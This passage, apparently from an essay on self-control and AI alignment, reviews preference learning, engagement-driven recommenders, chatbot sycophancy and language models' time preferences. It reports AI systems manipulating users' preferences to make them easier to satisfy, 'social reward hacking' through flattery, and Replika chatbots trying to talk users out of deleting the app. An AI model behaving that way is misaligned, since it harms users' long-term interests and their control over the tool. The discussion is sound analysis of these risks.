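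The second repair is to discount both rewards at the same rate. If the short-term rate changes from 0.5 to 0.8, the total value of a daily pleasure worth 1 rises from 2 to 5, while the long-term reward does not gain value. The person may then plan a life around pleasures that used to be occasional lapses.

Armstrong's last suggestion is to look at how the person typically lives and choose a consistent reward that produces about the same mix, but more efficiently. The person could keep their indulgences if they see them as part of who they are, or drop them if they see them as sins. This respects more of the person's life than the other repairs do. But it needs a typical period to copy, and Nina has had two, one with weekly visits and one with none.

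### Asking what counts as a bias

In another post, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong proposes that a system should also learn a person's *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences and decisions. An influence on someone's choices would count as a bias only if that person would call it one. Someone who wishes they didn't procrastinate would have a bias, but someone who is happy to live for the moment would not. This avoids Evans and colleagues' assumption that discounting is never part of what people value.

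Meta-preferences can conflict too. Many people would agree that their choice between two desserts shouldn't depend on what else is available. Someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy breaks that principle, but most people would think the choice was fine. Armstrong lets higher-level preferences overrule lower ones, so a wish to be imaginative could limit a wish to stop procrastinating. He admits it isn't clear how to weigh one level against another.

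A system could also manipulate the answers through its choice of questions. Armstrong suggests learning from the previous year's behaviour, which the system can no longer change. But behaviour doesn't fully reveal what a person endorses, and asking what they would have endorsed lets the system influence the answers again.

Nina's answers might also depend on how confident she is in her rules. While she was keeping her exercise rule, she would probably have called her reluctance to exercise a bias. After the lapse, she might say that she was never really a gym person, like Ainslie's student who decides that she can't talk in class. Saying so could protect her confidence in her other rules. A system that took the statement as her final judgment would be mistaking a step in her bargaining with herself for the result.

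### When the system can change the person

The methods above treat a person's selves as given, but an assistant that talks to Nina every day can affect which self she becomes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents this with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, actions change the state of the world and a fixed function gives the reward. In a dynamic reward Markov decision process, actions can also change θ, the person's state of mind. Each θ has its own reward function, so a person can judge the same event differently in different states of mind.

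Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure is worth 100. If the system adds up how Bob values each exposure at the time, three exposures total 100, so it has an incentive to change him. Carroll and colleagues also prove that under fairly broad conditions, a system with this objective will influence people if it plans far enough ahead and the influence would eventually make them easier to satisfy.

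They compare eight possible objectives and find a serious weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment's self, about that moment | Encourages the system to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Ignores earlier selves' objections to the change |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
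| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have become without the system | Rules out helping them to develop better preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each moment's self, with no influence allowed | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The present self, one step at a time | Still allows quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | A set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer may choose badly |
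| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

Locking in the initial reward doesn't even guarantee that the person will stay the same. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even after he wanted to stop.

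*ParetoUD* is a version of the unanimity test. A policy must be at least as good as inaction for every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another. For Nina's Tuesday, this would allow the short workout or the swim. Inaction always meets the first requirement, but it fails the second whenever another policy is better for some selves and no worse for the rest, as both plans are for Nina. The objection by Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, that inaction always satisfies the criterion therefore holds only when no such policy exists. Their practical worry is reasonable, because there may be no such policy when the selves disagree strongly.

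In principle, θ could include Nina's confidence, because Carroll and colleagues define θ to cover beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. But they assume the system already has a correct model of how θ changes, and they don't try to learn one from behaviour. None of their examples includes a person who keeps a rule to protect their own expectations.

Kanwal and Tran propose judging a system by the whole path along which a person's preferences develop. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. These change together with the person's beliefs and the outside world, and both the system's actions and the design of its interface affect them. The system tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole path, subject to limits on how it may change them:

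- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between the layers.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how much the person would regret the path when looking back from its end.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast the system may shift preferences, compared with a chosen baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids the system to increase the factual errors on which a person's preferences depend.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty* favours keeping the person's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

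This can represent Nina's bargain better than a single utility function can, because her rule could be part of her identity while her reluctance is an immediate want. But a system could achieve inner coherence by talking her out of caring about fitness, since that would end the conflict just as getting her to the gym would. She might endorse the result afterwards because her values would have changed, which is also why the final-reward objective is risky. The limit on influence would help only if the designer chose a suitable baseline. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention may be wrong for someone with an addiction. They leave the choice of baseline, the size of each limit and the ways of measuring conflict and regret for later research.

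Epistemic integrity raises a stranger problem for someone who relies on self-prediction. Suppose that, before the party, an assistant truthfully tells Nina that 60 percent of members who miss a week come back the next. She had put her own chance at 10 percent. She now thinks that going today would raise the chance of each later visit only from 60 percent to 90 percent, which is worth 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82. That is less than the 1 she loses by going, so she skips the gym. She has broken her rule because she heard something true, and if she keeps skipping, the 60 percent will turn out to be wrong for her. Kanwal and Tran define beliefs as beliefs about the world and the person's circumstances, so their constraint doesn't clearly cover this case. To extend it, a designer would have to decide what counts as an error in a forecast that affects whether it comes true.

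## Recommender systems and chatbots that learn from divided users

Recommender systems already learn from people who bargain with themselves, though there may be no published learning algorithm that models such a person. A platform that recommends videos or posts mostly records what people click on and how long they stay, and often treats a longer visit as a sign that they got more of what they wanted.

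Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. Their model shows how a platform can make the host's mistake even if its only goal is to make its users happy.

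### When a visit outlasts the wish for it

The model's user sees one item after another and has an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2, much like the short-run and long-run selves of earlier dual-self models. Four numbers determine how a visit goes:

- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one item takes.
- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
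- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 wants another. Once system 2 is done, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, which then moves on to the next item before system 2 can decide to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v − W from each. System 1 then keeps the visit going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs the user W. The expected totals are

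session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the utility would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user doesn't visit at all.

Suppose that W is 1 and v is 1.5. The table shows what happens when the platform changes its content.

| Content | p | q | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Harder to stop | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
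| Interesting for longer | 0 | 5/6 | 6 | 3 |
| As hard to stop as the user will tolerate | 0.714 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 0 |

Both changes in the middle rows lengthen the average visit from 5 items to 6. One makes the user worse off and the other better off, but a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps raising p, visits get longer until p passes 0.714, when the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value that maximises session length always leaves the user with a utility of zero.

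Making content more moreish doesn't always lower utility, because the same qualities may appeal to both systems. If raising p by 0.1 also raises v by 0.08, then at a p of 0.5, v is 1.9 and utility is 3.5, up from the original 2.5. A longer visit can also be worse for the user without any impulsiveness. If a platform replaces a short instructional video with a padded series, q might rise to 0.9 while v falls to 1.2. The visit doubles to 10 items, but its utility falls to 2.

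The user in this model has no willpower once a visit has begun. System 2 can decide not to visit, but it can't treat one more video as a test case for later choices, as Ainslie's theory would allow. Someone who kept a rule of stopping after three videos would have short visits, which the platform might attribute to dull content. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave out habits that build up over time, and they define the user's real interests as those of system 2.

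They suggest several ways for a platform to find out more. It could ask people how long they had meant to stay, check whether fewer people visit as the average visit gets longer, or insert a suggested break. A user who is still interested will carry on after the break, whereas one who was merely hooked will probably leave, so a large number of departures suggests that p is high.

With a p of 0.5 and a q of 0.8, the formulas imply that a two-item visit is worth 0.42 on average and a ten-item visit 2.64. Longer visits are worth more because they usually mean that system 2 stayed interested. But raising p from 0 to 0.5 still lowers the value to the user by 1 per visit. A platform that used satisfaction surveys to compare long visits with short ones would therefore miss the harm. It would do better to compare satisfaction before and after it changed the content.

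### Training the algorithm by refusing

Users can also try to change what the algorithm shows them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worth the effort. In his model, system 2 decides whether to start a recommended item, and system 1 decides how long to continue. The algorithm is designed to maximize engagement. It has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves, and it updates its estimate of the user's type after every recommendation.

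In one of Shirali's examples, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that calm music is worth 10 to this listener each time and the singer 8, but the singer keeps them listening twice as long. Most other users are happy to hear the singer, so the algorithm recommends the singer.

The listener can refuse. This costs them 8 now, but it reveals their type, and from the next recommendation on they get calm music. If they discount each further recommendation by a factor γ, refusing is worth 10γ/(1 − γ) and accepting the singer every time is worth 8/(1 − γ). Refusing is better if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which here must be longer than 5 recommendations. In general, the critical horizon is

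r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)),

where r(b) is the reward from the item the user really prefers and r(a) is the reward from the tempting one. If the singer were worth 9, the horizon would have to be longer than 10. A listener with a shorter horizon goes on accepting the singer, and what they lose by this grows with every recommendation. (If enough other users also wanted calm music, the algorithm would offer it from the start and nobody would need to refuse anything.)

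Now suppose the app adds a button for showing disinterest, and pressing it is a nuisance worth −1. The listener can press it and still play the singer just under half the times the singer comes up. At that rate, recommending the singer produces no more listening than recommending calm music, so the algorithm gains nothing by continuing to recommend the singer. In the first round, the listener gets about 4 from the singer and loses 1 to the click, for a net of 3 instead of 0. The critical horizon drops from 5 to 3.5 because the listener gives up less enjoyment to communicate what they want.

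Shirali assumes that system 2 discounts exponentially, so a listener who means to refuse will do so, but a β-δ discounter might not. With a β of 0.5, the listener in the example would need a horizon longer than 9 to refuse today, but only longer than 5 to plan to refuse next time. Someone with a horizon between 5 and 9 could keep planning to start training the algorithm tomorrow for as long as they used the app. An easy-to-use button would especially help such a person, since it reduces the immediate sacrifice.

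These results are purely mathematical. Shirali cites empirical work by others in which users act in ways that distinguish them from people with different tastes, but no experiment has measured the critical horizon. Real users also may not know what the algorithm learns from their refusals.

### What users say about their feeds

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter (now X) for their paper *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm had chosen for each, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

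Twitter users rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political tweets it chose lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. The extra time therefore came with little gain in what users said they valued, and with a loss for political tweets.

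This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' claim that engagement is a better guide for some kinds of content than others, but it is not evidence of weak self-control in particular. People may reply to an infuriating tweet because they think someone ought to, and still wish they had never seen it. The survey also took place in one sitting, so it recorded what people thought of the tweets as they read them, not whether they later regretted the time spent.

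When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by stated preference, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards their opponents. Reflective preferences therefore aren't necessarily more fair-minded than impulsive ones. However, there were only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so the feed could include polite opponents only if the original feeds contained some.

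Two studies from 2026 asked people to describe the feed they wanted. In one, *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, participants preferred a feed built from an interview with them 48 percent of the time, preferred a baseline feed 29 percent of the time, and otherwise had no preference. A structured form that people filled in themselves did no better than chance. This suggests that conversation can bring out wishes that a settings page misses, though a substantial minority still preferred the feed that didn't use what they had said.

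Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers excluded people without such a gap, so the study can't show how common it is. Participants built a feed for an imaginary person, balancing accuracy and diversity against entertainment and relevance. They judged it better and more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement. But choosing for someone else removes the temptation, as choosing next week's lunch does, so the participants might not have stuck to such a feed themselves.

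### Inferring value from ratings and return visits

Since surveys are scarce and clicks are plentiful, some researchers have tried to extract both systems' preferences from data that platforms already have.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item an enrichment value u and a temptation value v. (In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, v is instead the value to system 2.) People choose items by one weighted average of u and v and rate them by another, and the main assumption is that enrichment has more weight in ratings than in choices. A learner that knows both sets of weights can work out u and v from an item's choice score and rating score.

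They also take account of what the user would do instead. Suppose that enrichment has a weight of 0.4 when people choose, and consider these made-up options:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Reality show | 3 | 9 | 6.6 |
| Scrolling on a phone | 1 | 7 | 4.6 |
| Studying for an exam | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |

If the alternative is scrolling, a user who is offered only the documentary will scroll on their phone instead. The reality show is the better recommendation, since the user will watch it and get 3 instead of 1. But if the alternative is studying, either programme would draw the user away from something better, so the system should recommend nothing, although a platform that earns money from viewing has a reason to recommend something anyway.

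Anwar and colleagues' method outperformed methods that ignored temptation, in simulations and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. That is encouraging, but film ratings can't confirm that people are more reflective when they rate. Viewers may give a worthy film five stars because they think they ought to have liked it. The assumption that ratings are more reflective is normative, and Armstrong and Mindermann say every such learner needs assumptions of this kind.

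Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use return visits instead. The researchers, who worked at Meta, assume that every session makes a further visit more likely for a while. The pull of a moreish session fades quickly, while the pull of a useful one lasts. They model the rate of visits at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))],

where the sum covers all past sessions, t′ is the time of each, and μ is the rate at which the person would visit anyway. The numbers α₁ and α₂ are how many extra visits a session triggers through system 1 and system 2. The decay rates are β₁ and β₂, and β₁ is the larger. (They have nothing to do with the β of β-δ discounting.)

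Suppose β₁ is 2 per day and β₂ is 0.1 per day. Three days after a session, less than 1 percent of the return visits it will trigger through system 1 are still to come, compared with 74 percent of those through system 2. Two sessions can therefore lead to the same number of return visits but at different times. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data on the timing of visits identifies both parts. A recommender could then aim for α₂ and ignore α₁.

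So far they have tested the model only on simulated users who behave as it assumes, and they acknowledge that the model leaves out long-term addiction. A gambler who returns to a betting site for years would look like someone who gets lasting value from it. Conversely, someone who stays away from a site because they no longer trust themselves to leave it would look like someone who never found it useful, even though system 2 enjoyed the first half hour of every visit.

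### Chatbots and immediate approval

The raters whose preferences shape a chatbot usually compare its answers within a single conversation. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, says this rewards answers that feel supportive at the time. Agreeing with users and accepting their view of a situation tends to earn approval, even when they would benefit more from hearing that they are wrong. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) also criticises training for considering only immediate preferences, and proposes tracking people over longer periods and using the results in training.

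The concern is plausible, and it closely resembles the platform's problem with session length. A high rating may mean an answer was useful or that it was flattering. Shirali imagines a therapy chatbot that keeps conversations going by offering validation while the client makes little progress. But a rating doesn't have to express an impulse. Raters can mark an answer down because they expect it to do harm later, just as a film-goer can score a film low even though they couldn't stop watching it.

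There is much less evidence about what happens to users over time. *Position* relies in part on a press account of one person whose late-night chat with an assistant grew over several days into an all-consuming story, while their sleep and eating suffered. The account shows that this can happen, but not how often or whether training on ratings caused it. To find out, researchers could ask people to judge the same advice immediately and again a month later, then train one model on each set of judgments.

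### How patient are language models?

A chatbot that gives advice about saving or dieting may also favour the present or the future for reasons unrelated to the user. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a standard test of patience. Each model saw a list of choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and reported the number of the first question at which it would choose to wait. The researchers converted the answers into discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95, where a higher number means more patience.

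The researchers then told the models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. A model that followed both instructions fully would shift by 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both of which reason before answering, came close. Some others, including GPT-4o, were less patient when told to think of the future. Two models gave the same answer whatever the instructions, and others' answers varied almost at random. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in a disaster, but no model's answers varied with its assigned country.

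All of these models are now old, but *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tested later models with larger sums, found that most of them still lacked an orderly pattern of discounting. Their willingness to wait did not consistently rise with the extra money on offer and fall with the delay, even in several models that reason at length. It makes little sense to ask whether such a model discounts exponentially or hyperbolically. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) allows that other kinds of function may suit AI systems better than those devised for people, and recommends checking whether a model's preferences are stable across contexts.

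Developers can also change these preferences by altering a model's internal activity. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) found a pattern of activity in Qwen3-32B that distinguished short-term from long-term answers. Strengthening or reversing this pattern while the model ran strongly shifted its choices toward or away from waiting for a larger sum. So a model's preferences about time may depend heavily on its instructions and on adjustments that users can't see.

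These experiments measure what a model picks when asked to choose for itself or to play a role. The model has no use for 20 cents at either date, and its choices are weak evidence of whether it would tell a real person to save more or to enjoy the money now.

### Asking a model to serve long-term interests

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) come closer to that question in *From Delegates to Trustees*, where they had language models vote on behalf of other people. They created 100 fictional American voters, each with a biography. As a *delegate*, the model predicted how the voter would vote on a policy. As a *trustee*, it estimated how good each outcome would be for that voter in the short and the long term, and a formula combined the estimates. One version of the formula was a weighted sum inspired by Fudenberg and Levine's dual selves.

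The researchers also recorded each model's own position on every policy, independent of any voter. The table shows how often the votes matched that position on contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage.

| Model | As delegate | As trustee, weighted to the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

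Across the four models, average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent. Most of the overall change came from particular groups of voters. Votes cast on behalf of Republicans matched the model's view 19 percent of the time under the delegate method and 62 percent under the trustee method. For Democrats, the figure fell slightly, from 92 to 86 percent.

On five topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food, trustee votes were usually closer to the expert position. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 percent to nearly 100. Fulay and colleagues see this as a benefit to weigh against the bias on contested policies. But the models' own views already matched the experts' on all of these topics. When the models were asked about a voter's long-term interests, their votes may have reflected their own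 views instead, which could explain both results. Testing them on questions where their own views contradict the experts' would help settle this.

Because the voters were fictional, nobody can check which votes would have served them better. Republicans who oppose immigration usually still oppose it the next morning, and would also oppose it if asked a year in advance, so voting against it is not much like eating a doughnut on the way to the café. The trustee method cannot distinguish voters who are short-sighted from voters who disagree with the model.

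## Whether help with self-control takes sides

An assistant that helps people resist temptation can misjudge their interests as easily as one that votes on their behalf. It may do so by assuming that any rule a person has set must be what they want in the long run.

### Impulse, rule and long-range interest

Imagine a dieter who overate for years and stopped by adopting a strict daily limit. She now turns down dinners with friends because she can't measure the food, and she is often cold and tired. An assistant could support her impulse of the moment, her rule, or the long-term interest the rule was meant to serve, a healthy life that she enjoys.

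| Occasion | Impulse | Personal rule | Long-range interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second packet of biscuits late at night | Eat | Stop | Stop |
| A friend's birthday dinner | Go and eat | Stay at home | Go and eat |
| Breakfast after a week of eating too little, with no appetite | Skip it | Skip it | Eat |

The biscuits are a typical self-control problem. At the birthday dinner, following her impulse serves her better than following her rule. At breakfast she isn't tempted to eat, so an assistant that equated self-control with resisting appetite would not detect a problem.

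Ainslie explains how a rule can defeat both the impulse and the long-range interest. People prefer an addictive pleasure for minutes or days, but they may prefer a compulsion such as extreme dieting or miserliness for years, while still sensing that they will regret it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, who likes cream cake, wishes he didn't because he is vain about his figure, and also wishes he were less vain. Elster can easily check whether he has kept a rule against cake, but not a rule against vanity, so the rule he adopts protects his vanity rather than his wish to be less vain.

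Ainslie cautions that Elster's wish to be less vain reveals a long-range interest only if it isn't just a way of getting the cake. An assistant should have the same doubt when a user says "I worry too much about my weight" as the dessert menu arrives. It would have better evidence if she said so after the meal as well.

An experiment by the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and his colleagues, which Ainslie describes, shows that people's choices depend heavily on what they can count. Participants chose repeatedly between a larger and a smaller sum, and taking the larger one made later choices worse. When taking the larger sum reduced later sums, most people soon learned to take the smaller one. When it instead lengthened the waits between choices in a game of fixed length, they kept taking the larger sum and earned less overall. Most of them switched once Herrnstein pointed out the delays.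 Ainslie admits that this tests awareness more than self-control, but it suggests that an assistant could do more than enforce people's existing rules. It could ask the dieter each evening whether she was glad of what she ate, and record her answers. The rule "Eat what you will be glad of later" would then be easier to check, and might become an alternative to the daily limit.

### The authority of the long-run self

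Behavioural welfare economists evaluate policies for people who make predictable mistakes, and they often side with the long-run self. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Economists who use the β-δ model commonly treat β as the mistake and ask what the person would choose without it.

One argument for this view is that nearly all the successive selves agree with it. In the weekly gym example, a visit d days away is worth −16/(1 + d) + 30/(2 + d), which is positive whenever d is more than 1/7. The member therefore wants to go until about three and a half hours before the visit, and enjoys the benefit the next day. Only the self of those last few hours objects, and only because the effort is so close.

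But that self is also the one who has to exercise. If twenty-nine households on a street vote that the thirtieth should sweep the road, the size of the majority doesn't make the arrangement fair. A defender of the long-run view can answer that the selves take turns, since this Tuesday's self enjoys the results of earlier Tuesdays. This answer works well for repeated small efforts, but it is weaker when one self makes a single large sacrifice for the benefit of the others.

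The economist Thomas Schelling asked what an outsider should do when a person's present and future selves disagree. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1983), he recalls a film of *Moby Dick* in which Captain Ahab has just lost his leg. Ahab begs the sailors not to let the blacksmith burn the wound closed, but they hold him down while it is done. Nearly everyone thinks the sailors are right to ignore him. Schelling thought so too, but couldn't see how to prove it, because nobody who makes that judgment is feeling the hot iron. Ahab's gratitude afterwards wouldn't prove it either, because it would come from a self who got the benefit and no longer felt the pain.

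The case is easy in practice because Ahab's life is at stake. Most requests to an assistant are more like another of Schelling's examples, in which a woman asks before childbirth not to be given an anaesthetic, even if she begs for it. Her later self knows how much it hurts. Her earlier self has thought about the matter calmly, which helps in comparing distant consequences but not in judging pain.

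Tyler Cowen goes further and defends the impulsive self in *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation* (1991). He objects that writers on self-control usually identify the person with the self who makes the rules and treat the impulsive self as an obstacle. He argues that the impulsive self may be the source of spontaneity and much of life's enjoyment, and that it can be right to resist a rule-making self that has become too powerful. The dieter at the birthday dinner fits his argument well.

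Even if the dieter values spontaneity, she may find it hard to leave room for it. She may approve of enjoying herself in general and still refuse every particular dinner, because no single dinner is essential and each one threatens her rule. Unless she acts on impulse, she might never go to a party. One could reply that a wise long-run self would leave room for spontaneity, so Cowen's cases show that rules can be bad, not that impulses deserve authority. This reply is right about the dieter's deepest interests, but it underestimates how hard it is for her to make exceptions.

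Her case also makes it hard to give authority to whatever a person prefers in advance. She would probably still choose the limit if asked a day or a month ahead. Choosing in advance removes the influence of cravings that last an hour, but not of a compulsion that lasts for years.

### Is there a true self to find?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden doubt that economists can find the self whose judgment they want to follow. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), they say that behavioural welfare economists treat a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and then try to work out what that agent would choose if the shell caused no errors. The paper calls this procedure *preference purification*.

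Infante and colleagues argue against the belief that correcting errors would leave a single consistent set of preferences. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine a "SuperReasoner" who has the same feelings as this customer but reasons perfectly. The SuperReasoner might still choose differently depending on the display, because wanting cake more when it is in plain sight isn't an error of logic. Psychology gives no reason to expect perfect reasoning to remove the effect.

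Self-control is a harder case for Infante and colleagues than the cafeteria. Someone who takes the cake at the front of the counter may have no complaint, but many smokers say they are making a mistake as they light the cigarette. An assistant would be foolish to ignore that. It can treat "please help me stop" as a request from someone entitled to make it, but Infante and colleagues' point still means it can't claim to have discovered the smoker's true preferences. Nor can it infer anything from the request about the smoker's other choices, or about people who have made no such request.

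The philosopher Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, gives all of a person's successive selves equal moral standing, so there is no need to look for a true self. In this view, the present self has more power only because it comes first. It can pursue its own principles, but it has to protect health, education, income and anything else the later self would need to pursue different ones. A young athlete, for example, may train for a professional career but should also get an education in case her later self wants another life.

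Viganò thinks a later self may abandon an earlier plan if the person's core principles have changed. If they haven't, she thinks it makes no sense for the later self to drop a plan it still wants to carry out. A passing craving for cake would therefore not justify breaking the diet, but a considered decision to stop caring about thinness would. Her theory also counts against the diet in its present form, since poor health would limit the dieter's later selves whatever they came to value.

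This theory separates a lapse from a change of mind better than the long-run standard does, but the two can look identical for weeks. The theory is also less useful when the stakes are small, because a single missed workout hardly affects anyone's ability to live by their principles.

### Standards for the helper

If nobody can say which self is the real one, perhaps an AI system should follow a standard for good helpers instead. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the assumption that a system is aligned with a person when it satisfies that person's preferences. Preferences change, conflict across contexts, and are often constructed on the spot from a person's reasons and values, so it is unclear what satisfying them would mean. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system with a narrow task should meet the standards of that task, and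 that a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards.

In many everyday cases, a helper's role settles how they should respond. A waiter brings a customer's cake without comment, while a dietitian would ask about it. Few people would think the waiter had betrayed the customer's long-run self, because customers know that a waiter's job is to serve what they order. A shopping app and a health coach built on the same language model could likewise treat the same request differently.

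A general assistant does a waiter's job one minute and a dietitian's the next, and people may disagree about what a good assistant would do for the dieter. Some would want it to help her keep to the limit she set, and others would want it to ask whether she is well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that people have worked out such norms for doctors and teachers, who face the same conflicts. But those norms took a long time to develop, and people can usually tell whether they are talking to a doctor.

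Law offers a more specific standard. A *fiduciary* is someone, such as a trustee or doctor, with a legal duty of loyalty and care to a person who relies on them. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, describe two reasons for such duties. One is that the person has handed over power and is vulnerable. The other is that no contract can list everything the fiduciary should do, so a court must be able to review their conduct afterwards. Both reasons apply when someone lets an assistant manage their calendar, shopping and diet.

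Trustees and company directors also have a *duty of impartiality* when their beneficiaries' interests conflict. They don't have to treat everyone equally, but self-interest and favouritism must not affect how they balance those interests. Benthall and Shekman discuss conflicts between different people. Extending the duty to one person's successive selves would rule out some common arrangements. A delivery company earns more when the impulsive self gets its way, and a company that sells diet subscriptions earns more when the strict self does, so neither should decide how hard to push the person.

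The duty would leave the balance open, since an honest fiduciary could side with the dieter's rule or with her friends. Fiduciary law sometimes adopts an expert standard. The *prudent investor rule*, for example, requires trustees to manage money by the accepted principles of portfolio theory, whatever each beneficiary thinks about risk. Medicine could supply a similar standard for when a diet is dangerous, but no expert standard covers how often a healthy person should choose the party over the gym.

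### When the helper shapes the answer

All these positions assume that a person's wishes exist before the assistant acts. Armstrong's example in *Humans are not agents* removes that assumption. A person's long-term preference is not to live beyond a hundred, but each year they want to live until the next, and they predictably always will. Their short-term preferences therefore add up to living forever.

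Suppose an AI system manages a person's calendar and must arrange a meeting with one of two philosophers. One will persuade the person to follow their long-term preferences, the other their short-term ones, and whichever they meet first will convince them permanently. Asking the person to choose between the two kinds of preference doesn't solve the problem, because they have not yet formed a view and the wording of the question could affect their answer. The system is supposed to satisfy the person's preferences, but its choice of meeting determines what those preferences will be.

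The example is artificial, but helpfully so, because the system has to choose one philosopher. A real assistant could tell the person how much the order matters and let them pick, or arrange a debate, which would at least stop it from deciding in secret. But a debate also has an order of speakers, and somebody has to decide when the person has heard enough. Hearing both sides doesn't remove the influence either. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' trial, meeting both future selves still influenced people, though in both directions.

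In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) think this influence will grow as people form lasting relationships with AI systems that remember them and act for them. They warn of *social reward hacking*, in which a system uses social cues such as flattery to get longer conversations or higher ratings in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it, but some companies do seem to welcome attachment. Kirk and colleagues report that Replika's chatbots have tried to talk users out of deleting the app.

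They describe three dilemmas that arise within a single user:

- The conflict between *present and future selves* is whether to satisfy immediate wishes or challenge them for the user's long-term benefit, and how to weigh one against the other.
- The *boundary between self and system* is how a user's decisions can remain their own when the system keeps shaping what they want.
- The third conflict is between *AI companionship and human relationships*, since a companion that never disagrees may ease loneliness while making other people harder to put up with.

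For the first dilemma, Kirk and colleagues suggest that a system could deliberately make some help harder to get, so that people keep their own skills. It could also use sound arguments to encourage a change in behaviour, "if this is sought by the user". That condition is sensible, but a user who seeks persuasion on Sunday may resent it by Tuesday. The second dilemma makes the first harder, because a user who has spent a year with a persuasive assistant may seek changes that the assistant led them to want.

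### How each kind of help changes the bargain

An assistant can change the bargain Ainslie describes by affecting a person's confidence in a rule, even if it does nothing about the temptation. For example, *keeping records* might help Nina, the gym member who stopped going after a party. After her lapse, she thought that going would raise the chance of each later visit from 10 percent to only 30 percent, but she needs a rise of about 37 points to justify the effort. If a record of the 20 weeks she attended raised the second figure to 47 percent, that would be enough to get her back.

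The same record could keep her away if it made one missed week look harmless, since she would then risk less by skipping. Records also favour whatever they count. A log of every meal makes the dieter's limit easier to enforce but leaves out the value of an evening with friends.

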